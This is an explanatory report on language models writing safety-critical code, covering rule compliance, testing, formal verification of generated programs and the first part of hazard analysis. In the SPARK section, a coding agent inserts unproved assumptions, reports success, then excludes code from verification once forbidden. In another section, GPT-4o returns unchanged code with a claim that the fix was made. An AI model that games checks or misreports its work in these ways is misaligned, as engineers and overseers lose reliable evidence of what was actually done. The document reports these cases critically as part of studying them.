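In MISRA C:2012, developers may never break a mandatory rule, may depart from a required rule if they justify it in writing, and should normally follow an advisory rule. Static analysis tools can check code against most of the rules in seconds.

### Rule violations and working code

Umer asked five free chatbots for C++ code that implements popular checksum algorithms, and told them to make it comply fully with the MISRA C++ standard, without naming an edition. (A checksum is a number calculated from a message, which lets the receiver detect corruption.) Umer checked the programs, which were 52 to 69 lines long, against the 2008 edition, and none complied. PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analysis tool, found 13 violations in the code from DeepSeek-V3, 18 from GPT-4o, 25 from Microsoft Copilot, 32 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 67 from Meta AI. DeepSeek's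 program was the only one that failed to compile.

The total number of violations is a poor guide to how dangerous the code is. Two lines of test code account for 16 of GPT-4o's 18 violations. All five programs broke the shift rule described above, but GPT-4o's code never shifts a number larger than 254, so the result fits into 16 bits and is correct.

Umer also showed GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini one of their own violations each, and all three corrected it. However, Gemini was asked only to remove an early exit from the main program, and it also added stand-in versions of the checksum functions, one of which it labelled non-standard. An engineer who pasted in the whole answer could have replaced the original functions without noticing.

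Öztop (2026) ran a similar comparison for C in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* and also checked whether the code worked. Öztop tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Claude, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. The paper gives two different versions for Gemini and lists Claude as "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", so the versions of these two are uncertain. Each product wrote each of two programs three times, with instructions to break no MISRA C rules.

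The easier program calculated a common checksum. The products averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations, and all except GitHub Copilot produced working code every time. These counts are far below Umer's, which suggests that newer models do better, but Umer also counted violations in test code, which Öztop left out.

The harder program was an encoder for a method called COBS, which rewrites a message so that it contains no zero bytes. A zero can then mark the end of each message. The results were much more mixed:

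| Product | Average violations per run | Runs that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 2 of 3, and the third after a correction |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Claude's code broke the fewest rules but worked in only one of three runs. In the other two, it added extra zeros, which a receiver would probably interpret as the end of the message. A static analysis tool would not flag this, because writing a zero is legal C. ChatGPT's code worked every time but had five times as many violations as Claude's.

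Öztop calls this a "compliance paradox" and suggests that Claude may follow coding standards at the expense of the program's logic, but three runs are too few to establish that. ChatGPT also wrote a decoder that nobody had asked for, which gave the tool more code to check for violations. The three products with the most violations worked more often than Claude but less often than ChatGPT, so there is no consistent trade-off between following the standards and producing working code. The safer conclusion is that the number of violations barely predicts whether the code works.

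The total number of violations is not a good measure of safety because it counts every violation equally, however serious. Of the 132 violations in the COBS programs, 68 were functions with more than one exit. These break an advisory rule, but many programmers prefer to leave a function early when they detect an error. Three other violations involved calculating an invalid memory address, which could crash a device or corrupt its data.

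### Comparison with code written by people

*Generation and Verification* (October 2026) adds a human baseline, using 822 examples of production code from the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO. Two checkers for C found averages of 2.45 and 2.20 violations per function in the engineers' code, more than in any of the generated versions. In C++, however, the human code had the fewest violations of coding patterns.

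The checkers flag any C function that lacks its own safety check, even if another part of the program has already made sure that the value is valid. Code that repeats every check therefore scores better, so the C result doesn't show that the models wrote safer code. In embedded systems, the repeated checks add branches that take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the program will run.

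A related false alarm appears in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026). The researchers could not count some generated modules as verified because the tool Cppcheck found violations of required rules. But Cppcheck also found violations in their reference version, and these disappeared when the researchers excluded the shared header files.

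In a much larger study of rule findings, *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran three static analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for programming-contest problems. Even programs that passed the same tests differed widely in their findings. Among correct solutions to hard problems, the tool Pylint reported an average of 9.7 findings for OpenAI's o3, 12.4 for Claude Opus 4, 16.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59.4 for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B. For most models, the largest share of the findings concerned style.

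Programs that passed the tests were also longer on average than those that failed, which gives the tools more to flag. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, findings per correct program rose from 5.2 on easy problems to 13.9 on hard ones, but findings per 100 lines fell from 46 to 34. The tools found hardly any security problems. Huang and colleagues explain that short contest programs offer few opportunities for them, so the low count is not evidence that the models write secure code.

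### Cruise control in a simulator

Static analysis may be more useful as feedback than as a score. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) gave models error messages from a compiler and two analysis tools, along with examples of earlier repairs, and had them try again. Across 5,000 C tasks, the rate of security defects in code from CodeLlama 7B fell from 49% to 19%. CodeLlama is a small, old model, so its starting rate is weak evidence about current models. The researchers also measured part of the improvement with CodeQL, one of the tools that supplied the feedback.

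Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, extended this kind of loop to a driving simulator and used it to produce an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model small enough for a car manufacturer to run on its own computers without sending confidential data elsewhere.

Each version of the code had to contain the right function, compile, satisfy Cppcheck (including its MISRA checks) and pass a set of unit tests, which test one function at a time. If a version failed, the model wrote another. The model received no details of failed unit tests, because it might otherwise have fitted the code to those tests. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass everything. Of these, an average of 8 were spent on the unit tests and 4.3 on Cppcheck.

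The three finished functions then controlled a simulated car following another whose behaviour varied at random. All three kept the cars about 10 metres apart, mostly between 8 and 12, and never braked harder than the 5 m/s² limit.

A constant distance of 10 metres is not safe at every speed. Kirchner and Knoll took their requirements from ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which sets a minimum distance that grows with speed. If the minimum gap is one second, for example, 10 metres is enough only up to 36 km/h.

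The braking limit raises a similar problem. If both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 10 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. The car behind, braking at 5 m/s², needs 40 metres even if it reacts instantly, so it hits the front car. The limit does not apply to emergency braking, so a real car would need another function to take over in time, and engineers would have to test that handover too.

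Simulations that randomly vary the behaviour of one car also leave out a vehicle cutting in from the next lane, a camera blinded by the sun, and a processor that responds too late. Even for the situations that a simulation includes, the 3/*n* rule means that the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 independent drives without a failure. Kirchner and Knoll leave mathematical proof and road tests to future work.

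### Passing every test without making the change

The cruise control was new software with tests written for it. Engineers spend much of their time changing existing programs, whose tests may not cover the change. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B on 212 real changes from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

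Half of the 187 bug fixes had taken the original developers four lines or fewer, and the 25 new features had a median of 15 lines. Each model received the file and a description of the change, and had one attempt. The researchers compiled the result, analyzed it and ran the project's own tests where they could. Two doctoral students then independently inspected every change and agreed on all of them.

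GPT-4o did best, but the students judged only 69 of its 212 changes (33%) correct. Its changes passed the tests far more often, in 124 of the 143 cases where the researchers could run them. The gap was especially wide for FFmpeg, where GPT-4o's changes passed the tests in all 56 cases but only 10 of 75 were correct. At least 46 changes therefore passed every test without doing what the developers had asked for.

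This was possible because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. In 15 of the 212 cases, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, so the code still passed every test it had passed before. In at least one of these cases, the output included a statement that the problem had been fixed.

Other failures were harder to see. In the jansson library, the code freed the memory holding a piece of text and then used that text in an error message. The developers fixed this by creating the message before freeing the memory. GPT-4o and Ministral3 changed something else and left the fault in place, while Qwen3-Coder changed nothing.

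Some of the successes may also overstate the models' ability. In 20 of its 69 correct changes, GPT-4o reproduced the developers' code exactly, possibly because that code was in its training data. On FFmpeg, it succeeded with 7 of 45 changes made before its training cutoff and 3 of 30 made afterwards. This difference is consistent with that explanation, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

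These success rates no longer reflect what models can do. GPT-4o was about two years old when the study appeared, and it could not run its code and try again, which coding agents now do. Many of the programs agents wrote for the 2026 repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment never failed. But the gap between passing the tests and being correct comes from the tests, so it will remain for any mistakes newer models still make.

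### Tests written by models

If missing tests let faulty changes through, engineers could ask a model to write more tests. In *EmbC-Test*, Harnot, Komarnicki and colleagues (2026) tried this at Hydac Software, a German company where an engineer needs about an hour to write one test for embedded C code. A model given no information about the project often calls functions that don't exist, so the researchers' program uses retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the company's source code and existing tests for passages related to a requirement and adds the five best matches to the request.

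With these passages, 84.5% of the generated tests ran successfully, compared with 62.4% when the program added random passages and 50.5% when it added none. The generated tests covered up to 43% of the code's branches, whereas the company's own tests covered 76%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since engineers had refined the company's tests for months and the generated ones came from a single run. Harnot and colleagues do not name the two models they used.

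Two experts also reviewed some of the tests. For the best version of the program, they accepted 38.9% unchanged, wanted changes to 55.6% and rejected 5.6%. These percentages could come from as few as 18 judgments. Harnot and colleagues estimate that generating and correcting tests for 57 requirements would take 19 hours, compared with 57 hours to write them all by hand. The program may save time, but the study did not measure whether its tests find faults.

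*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared how well tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and the projects' existing tests detected 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A test counted as detecting a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. The model's tests detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the existing tests detected 5 (17%). Across the whole study, which also included 23 other tasks, the model's tests covered 88.5% of lines and the human-written tests covered 84.8%, so coverage did not reveal the difference in bug detection.

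The comparison does not show that the model is a better tester, because the model had received a description of each bug and its correction, while people had written the existing tests without knowing about the bug. Bugs that survive until they need a correction are also mostly ones that existing tests missed. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the difference in information and recommend using a model when a developer fixes a bug, to make sure that the same bug does not return. That is useful, but an aircraft supplier mainly needs to find unknown faults.

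### Inputs, branches and results that the tests miss

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, October 2026), which examined 14,320 test files that four models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B, each prompted in four ways. About 72% of the files ran properly and could be scored. GPT-5.4 had the lowest share of unusable files, at 13%, compared with 65% for Qwen3-Coder.

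The researchers first looked at which inputs the tests used. Where a function accepts a true-or-false value, the tests nearly always tried both true and false. But they tried a negative number in only 24% of the cases where one was possible, a missing value (null) in 35%, and an empty text or list in 39%. Models seem to choose good test values when the code itself suggests them, but to overlook others.

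To examine the branches, the researchers deliberately damaged the code and checked whether any test detected it. The tests detected the removal of error-handling code only 10% of the time. For default branches, which run when none of the listed cases applies, they detected the damage 31% of the time. This is worrying for safety-critical software, because its error handling takes over when a sensor fails or a value makes no sense. Such code may rarely run in normal service, so a fault that the tests miss could go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

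The last part of the analysis concerned assertions, the statements in a test that compare the actual result with the expected one. The researchers altered the results that functions returned, and the tests caught 84% of these changes. But when a result contained several values and the researchers replaced them with defaults, the tests caught only 53 of 163 changes. Many tests probably checked that a result existed without checking what was in it.

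Better prompting helped with some of these weaknesses. With a plain request, GPT-5.4 tried null in 33% of the possible cases. This rose to 69% when it wrote a plan and then saw which deliberate changes its tests had missed. With the same prompting, its score for error handling was still only 13%. Negative and empty inputs were also weak points in a separate set of 700 simple functions, so the complexity of the code does not fully explain the omissions. Shi and colleagues note that human testers also favour normal inputs, but they did not test people on the same functions. Newer models may well test more of the unusual inputs, and the same method could show whether they do.

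### A test copied from faulty code

Shi and colleagues treated the existing code as correct. They counted a test as wrong when its expected result differed from the code's output, which happened 623 times. This is reasonable for regression testing, which checks that later changes don't alter what the program does. But if the code is faulty, a test counted as wrong may be correct, and one that passes may fail once the fault is fixed.

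The spoiler function with the misplaced brackets shows how. The spoilers should stay down in flight, but the code reads:

`return (on_ground && lever_pulled) || auto_armed;`

Suppose an engineer gives a model this line, without the requirement, and asks for tests that achieve full MC/DC. The model works out what the code will return for each input and writes that down as the expected result:

| Test | On the ground | Lever pulled | Automatic mode armed | Expected result, copied from the code | Result under the requirement |
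|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | rise | rise |
| 2 | false | true | false | stay down | stay down |
| 3 | true | false | false | stay down | stay down |
| 4 | false | true | true | **rise** | **stay down** |

Tests 1 and 2 isolate the aircraft's position, tests 1 and 3 isolate the lever, and tests 2 and 4 isolate the automatic mode. The set therefore achieves full MC/DC, the strictest coverage that DO-178C requires, and all four tests pass. But test 4 passes only if the spoilers rise in flight. If another engineer later moves the brackets to the right place, test 4 will fail, and the engineer may conclude that the correction was a mistake.

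A model given only the requirement could not copy the fault in the code, although it could still misread the requirement. The Hydac program includes both the requirement and passages of source code in its request, so an expected result could come from either. An engineer reviewing such tests should work out the expected results from the requirement before looking at the model's.

### Which check finds which failure

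None of these experiments focused on units or timing, which also cause errors in control software. Suppose a cruise control has to keep a one-second gap and receives the car's speed as 20 metres per second. If the code treats the number as kilometres per hour, it will keep a gap of 5.6 metres instead of 20. The code breaks no MISRA rule, and a unit test written by someone who made the same mistake would pass. Simulations can also miss timing errors. Kirchner and Knoll ran their simulation on a powerful desktop computer, so it could not show whether the function would respond in time on a car's processor.

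| Failure | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | An encoder adds zeros to a message that should contain none, as in Öztop's COBS task | Tests whose expected results come from the requirement or a trusted reference; machine-checked proof, if someone has stated the requirement precisely enough |
| Missed edge case | A function fails when a list is empty or a sensor value is missing | Tests at and beyond the limits of every input; deliberate damage to the code, to see whether the tests notice |
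| Rule violation | A shift gives different results on different processors | Static analysis |
| Misread requirement | The spoilers rise in flight because the brackets are in the wrong place | Review by a second person who compares both the code and the tests with the requirement |
| Unit or timing error | The code reads metres per second as kilometres per hour, or brakes too late | For units, tests of the connected system with realistic values; for timing, analysis and measurement on the processor that will run the code |

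## Machine-checked proof of generated code

A program verifier tries to prove that code meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do, for every input the specification allows. Tests try only some of a program's inputs. Proof is attractive for generated code because the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. However, the specification must be precise enough for a machine. An engineer can write one for the spoiler function, but it is hard to see how an examiner could write one for a faithful summary of someone's messages.

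### How a verifier works

Suppose the spoiler software receives a command for the angle of the panels, in whole degrees, and must keep the angle between zero and a maximum. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, an engineer could write:

```
method LimitAngle(command: int, max: int) returns (angle: int)
  requires max >= 0
  ensures command < 0 ==> angle == 0
  ensures 0 <= command <= max ==> angle == command
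  ensures command > max ==> angle == max
{
  if command < 0 { angle := 0; }
  else if command > max { angle := max; }
  else { angle := command; }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which any code that uses the method must satisfy. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must be true when the method finishes. (The arrow `==>` means "if the left side is true, so is the right".) These four lines are the formal specification, and the lines between the braces are the code.

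The verifier turns each path through the code into logical questions, called proof obligations, without running the code. It passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the precondition but break a postcondition. For example, on one path the command is below zero and the code sets the angle to 0. A counterexample to the last postcondition on this path would need a command that is both below zero and above `max`. The precondition rules that out, so the postcondition holds on this path for every integer.

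If the engineer deletes the precondition, the solver can find a counterexample, such as a command of −3 and a maximum of −5, for which the code returns 0 but the last postcondition requires −5. Sometimes the solver runs out of time and produces neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The solver cannot follow a loop through every possible number of passes, so someone has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that adds the whole numbers up to *n*. Its invariant is that the total after *i* passes is *i*(*i* + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when *i* and the total are both zero. If it is true after *i* passes, the next pass adds *i* + 1 and makes the total (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2, so it is still true. The loop stops when *i* equals *n*, so the result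 is *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every *n*. The verifier must also show that the loop stops.

### A postcondition that zero satisfies

Now suppose the engineer replaces the three postconditions with a simpler one:

`ensures 0 <= angle <= max`

The original code still verifies, but so does a method whose only instruction is `angle := 0`, because zero always lies between zero and a non-negative maximum. An aircraft running this method would land with its spoilers down every time, even if the pilot pulled the lever. The proof is valid, but it establishes only that the angle stays in range.

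### Models that write proofs

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean generating code together with a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. It reports results for nine models on 6,861 tasks in three languages: Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and Lean (a language for both programs and mathematical proofs). Models could revise their answers after seeing the error messages, and had five attempts on most tasks.

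| Language | Solved by at least one of the nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The last column is the relevant one for an engineer who has only one model. Part of the gap between languages arises because they require the model to prove different things. Dafny's integers have no size limit, for example, whereas in Verus the model must also prove that a sum fits in a fixed-size integer. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models do worse in Lean because most of the Lean they were trained on was mathematics.

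The tasks were small, typically solvable in under 100 lines. In a sample of the successful answers, the researchers found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Some of the successful answers therefore proved something other than what was intended in the original task.

Later systems do better on related tasks. AxDafny, which Breen and colleagues presented in June 2026, lets a model revise its work up to 20 times in response to errors the verifier reports. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs with their invariants and other proof hints removed, it restored enough hints to verify 92.7% of the programs. The best result in 2024 was 68%. On 250 competition problems for which it also had to write the code, it produced a verified program for 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. It did so for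 only 28% of the hardest problems.

*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, that built a whole program: an interpreter for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The agent wrote the core in the theorem prover Rocq, along with specifications and proofs, and then converted the core into 2,848 lines of C++. This took less than half an hour, with no human help after the requirements. The program passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on randomly varied inputs without crashing.

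One of the proved properties is that instructions unrelated to memory leave the memory unchanged. But the agent chose the properties itself, and a model wrote the tests, so neither is an independent check that the agent understood the processor's manual. The agent did not finish in the same time when it used Dafny instead of Rocq. Fang and Xiong think this is because Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved when a proof fails, while Dafny's solver often timed out.

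The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, also shows how far proof-writing by models has come. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). For engineers, deciding what to prove is likely to become harder than writing the proof.

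### Security software in SPARK

Engineers write high-integrity software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language, and verify it with GNATprove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that coding agents wrote and verified in SPARK at the German company secunet, including encryption routines, secure network connections and a messaging client. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote specifications, code and invariants, and revised them until the proofs succeeded. Philipp directed and reviewed the work but wrote no code or proofs.

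GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations belong to one component that a person had written. The total is a poor measure of how much of the software's behaviour the proofs cover. For a few encryption routines with fairly simple mathematics, such as AES, the proofs show that the output is correct according to a mathematical model. For the newer encryption schemes, designed to resist quantum computers, and for all the communication protocols, they show only that the program never makes certain errors while running, such as overflowing a number or reading beyond the end of a list, so a routine that always returned zero could pass.

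Some serious faults survived the proofs. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, both sides calculate their encryption keys from the same values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of the values, but every proof still succeeded because no specification covered the order. When Philipp tested the software against OpenSSH, an independent program, the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed.

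The encryption scheme FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the agent's code packed two bits into each number for all of them, which is correct only for the smallest. The proofs succeeded here as well, and the code passed the published test cases for the smallest size. The test cases for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

The agent also cheated when it could not prove some obligations, by inserting a statement that GNATprove accepts without proof and then reporting success. Philipp noticed this in review and forbade it in the agent's instructions. The agent then began excluding code from verification in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be outside the proof. A person therefore needs to check what the agent left out as well as whether the remaining proofs succeeded.

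Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the software by hand. The estimate is based on a single comparison of six hours of supervision with six weeks of work by a junior developer, and Philipp calls it illustrative.

### Java controllers

Most industrial software is not in Dafny or SPARK. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore built FORGE, a system that lets a model write ordinary Java, within some restrictions on style, and then extracts a formal model of the controller. The formal model lists the controller's modes and the conditions for moving between them. Three tools check it:

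- Dafny checks the preconditions and postconditions of each transition.
- FDR4 searches for states in which the controller gets stuck or keeps changing state internally without ever responding.
- Isabelle, a theorem prover, tries to prove that some operation is always available and that the invariants hold.

FORGE turns any failure into instructions for the next version of the Java. Wei and colleagues tried it with Claude Opus 4.8 on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. None of 30 single attempts passed all the checks, and 11 did not compile. With feedback, all 15 runs passed after two or three rounds. In another 15 runs, the researchers withheld the verifiers' results and gave the language model only those of earlier checks, such as compiler errors. All of these runs ended with code that at least one verifier rejected.

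The tools found different faults. In one version of the gas-leak robot, the final mode had no outgoing transition. Dafny accepted this because there was no transition to check, and FDR4 accepted it too, but Isabelle could not complete its proof. FORGE's early templates produced obligations that were trivially true, so the researchers strengthened the templates and added a check for empty proofs.

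The proofs apply to the extracted model, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the meaning of the Java. FORGE also derives the Dafny contracts from the Java, so if the language model's code puts the controller in the wrong mode, the contract will probably contain the same mistake. A separate check confirms that every requirement has some corresponding code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether that code is correct. They regard the results as evidence for an assurance engineer to review.

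### Contracts for truck software

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* avoids that circularity by using contracts written from Scania's requirement documents. It covers two modules from Scania's trucks. One blocks gear changes that could make the motor spin too fast, and the other warns the driver when the power-steering fluid is low. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote C code for each module, and the verifier Frama-C checked it against the contracts.

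For the gearbox module, the proofs succeeded in all three reported runs, in under 18 seconds each. For the steering-fluid module, Frama-C reached its ten-minute limit in all three runs, although it had completed the proof of the Scania engineers' own version in about eight seconds. The timeouts leave the engineer without a proof, but they don't show that the generated code was wrong.

A contract about a function's results can also leave out other things the function does. A module might call a function that belongs to another part of the truck, and the proof would still succeed if the call did not affect the promised results. The researchers therefore built a second checker to confirm that a module calls only functions on an approved list. All the generated modules passed. The second checker does not yet cover the order of the calls, such as whether the code creates a stored value before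 writing to it.

Specifying and verifying each module took an engineer about two weeks. The steering-fluid requirements were so poorly written that the researchers had to read the existing code to understand some of them. A team developing a new module would have no existing code to read.

### Three ways for a verified program to fail

Figures for "verified" code can hide large differences in what someone has proved. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three "failure surfaces", which the angle limiter can illustrate:

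- Surface A is acceptance by the verifier. A limiter that returned every command unchanged would fail here, because the solver would find a command above the maximum.
- Surface B is the link between the proof and the specification. Suppose a separate file defines correct limiting, but the generated method has no postcondition that uses the definition. The verifier accepts the method without ever comparing it with the definition.
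- Surface C is the match between the specification and the real requirement. Suppose the postcondition does use the definition, but the definition only demands an angle between zero and the maximum. The method that always returns zero then passes.

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier Dafny system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on simple programming tasks. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the specification. The example in the system's prompt also had no postcondition. It listed expected results in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only at run time. The prompt is therefore a likely cause of the missing postconditions, although the researchers did not test this separately.

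Their check for surface B is quick but crude. It would reject `LimitAngle` as written above, even though its postconditions are complete, because they don't refer to a separate definition, and it would accept a postcondition that referred to a definition that is always true.

The researchers' own system enforces this check. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain many of these failures, but errors in the tests or in translating the programs could too.

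A stricter check turns each postcondition into a small program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. On one of the two sets, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) also had specifications that passed this check and a similar one for preconditions. The rest appeared to work but had inadequate specifications.

Those 535 successes came from 6,870 attempts, a rate of 7.8%. The best rate that Vempaty and colleagues cite from elsewhere is 5.5%, for GPT-5.5. The vericoding rates are far higher, but the model received a finished specification in those tests. The comparison is rough because the tasks and languages differ, but it suggests that writing a good specification is much harder for models than satisfying one.

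### Certifying a specification as weak or strong

An engineer can discover that a specification is weak by finding a wrong program that satisfies it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) turns this idea into evidence that anyone can recheck. The paper calls a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

A certificate of weakness consists of a second program that also verifies and an input for which the two programs return different results. For the limiter with the simplified postcondition, the second program is `angle := 0`. With a command of 30 and a maximum of 50, the original program returns 30 and the second returns 0.

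Programs can also be certified against specifications with less obvious gaps. Suppose the specification requires the angle to stay in range and requires the method to pass through any command that is already in range. It doesn't determine what the method returns for a command of 70 when the maximum is 50. One program could return 50 and another 0, and both would verify.

A certificate of strength uses a short extra method that calls the original method twice with the same input and requires the two results to be equal. When Dafny checks a call, it uses only the called method's specification and ignores its code, so it can prove the results equal only if the specification allows just one output for each input. The three original postconditions of `LimitAngle` determine one angle for each possible command, so the proof succeeds. The proof fails with the simplified postcondition, which guarantees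 only that the angle lies between zero and the maximum.

DafnyCert first attempts this proof. If it fails, the tool makes many small changes to the code, keeps the altered versions that still verify, and runs them on up to 200 inputs to look for results that differ from the original's. One method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The tool replaced the whole calculation with zero. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original method returned 462 and the altered one returned 0.

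Silva and colleagues applied the tool to 3,910 methods from two collections. It certified 91.3% of them automatically, and they completed the rest with additional work. In total, 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak, including many that had been labelled strong. In one collection, whose labels came from a language model's output, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong in single-method files were weak. People had labelled the 218 methods in the other collection, and 19 of the specifications they considered strong were weak.

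Experts also write incomplete specifications for real systems. Silva and colleagues cite IronFleet, verified software for coordinating many computers. Its code ensured that each request took effect only once, but its specification did not require this. Other researchers removed the protection against duplicate requests, and the altered code still passed verification.

A strong specification can still be wrong. If an engineer writes 5 degrees where the requirement calls for 50, the specification allows exactly one output for each command, but that output is often wrong. A weak specification isn't always defective, since a requirement may deliberately leave a choice open, such as which of several safe routes a vehicle takes. The certificates are most useful when only one answer is acceptable.

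### What lies outside the proof

Even a strong and correct specification covers only part of a working system. For the angle limiter, a typical proof would leave out:

- The requirement itself. Engineers may have chosen the wrong maximum angle, or overlooked the need to limit how fast the panels move.
- The sensors. The proof takes the inputs as given, so a faulty wheel sensor could still report that an aircraft in flight is on the ground.
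- The compiler. The proof concerns the source code, while the aircraft runs machine code. Philipp notes that the compiler for the SPARK collection is itself unverified, and Fang and Xiong assume that the conversion from Rocq to C++ is correct.
- Timing. A correct angle can arrive too late. When Breen and colleagues converted 127 verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition tests, 83 exceeded the time limit, partly because the conversion makes programs slower.
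- The hardware. The proof assumes that the processor works properly and that memory keeps its contents. A flipped bit could change the angle after the method has calculated it correctly.

The verifier and its solver could also contain errors. Specialists can extend the proof to cover some of these sources of error, for instance by using a verified compiler. For the rest, engineers need other evidence, such as timing measurements on the real processor and tests with faulty sensor readings.

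### Reviewing the specification instead of the code

Supporters of verification reply that a person must check something either way, and that a specification can be easier to check than code. A sorting program may be long and intricate, but its specification only requires that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input. The specification also stays the same when a model rewrites the program. In Philipp's view, the engineer only has to compare the specification with the standard, because the machine checks the proof.

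This argument doesn't hold for every program. Scania's steering-fluid module has 88 lines of C, but the contracts for its functions take 127 lines, and the contracts for the external functions it calls take another 109. The specification of `LimitAngle` is about as long as its code and follows the same three cases, so a reviewer who has misunderstood the requirement could easily approve both.

The reply is more convincing for short safety properties. The spoiler code with misplaced brackets passed four tests that achieved full MC/DC. A single postcondition would have exposed the error:

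`ensures !on_ground ==> !spoilers_rise`

This postcondition means that if the aircraft is not on the ground, the spoilers do not rise. The solver would soon find a counterexample, an aircraft in flight with the automatic mode armed. A pilot or safety engineer could compare the postcondition with the requirement without reading the code. The specification is weak by Silva and colleagues' definition, because code that never raised the spoilers would also satisfy it. The engineer would still need another postcondition, or tests, to show that the spoilers rise after landing.

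## Studies of hazard analyses and safety arguments written by models

Someone has to realise that spoilers rising in flight are dangerous before anyone can write a postcondition to prevent it. Engineers look for such dangers through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Some engineers now ask language models to draft these analyses and to write or review the arguments that a system is safe.

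Mistakes in hazard analyses are harder to notice than mistakes in code. A compiler, test or verifier may expose a fault in generated code, but a missing hazard triggers no failed test, because engineers write tests for the hazards they have listed. There is also no complete list of hazards to compare with, and Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, points out that nobody can confirm before a system enters service that an analysis has found every hazard. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident) for the same system.

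### Four ways a braking command can be unsafe

Many of the studies use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's research on accidents. Its premise is that accidents in complex systems often result from bad interactions between parts that each work as designed. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes an FAA-sponsored project in which specialists from several aviation regulators evaluated the method.

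The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. The next step is a diagram showing which parts control which others. The analyst then asks of every command in the diagram when it would be unsafe. For example, an automatic emergency brake, the system on which Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with human experts, sends the command to brake. At 72 km/h, that command can be unsafe in four ways:

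| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give the command | A pedestrian steps into the road and the car keeps going |
| It gives the command when braking is dangerous | The car brakes hard for a shadow, with a lorry close behind |
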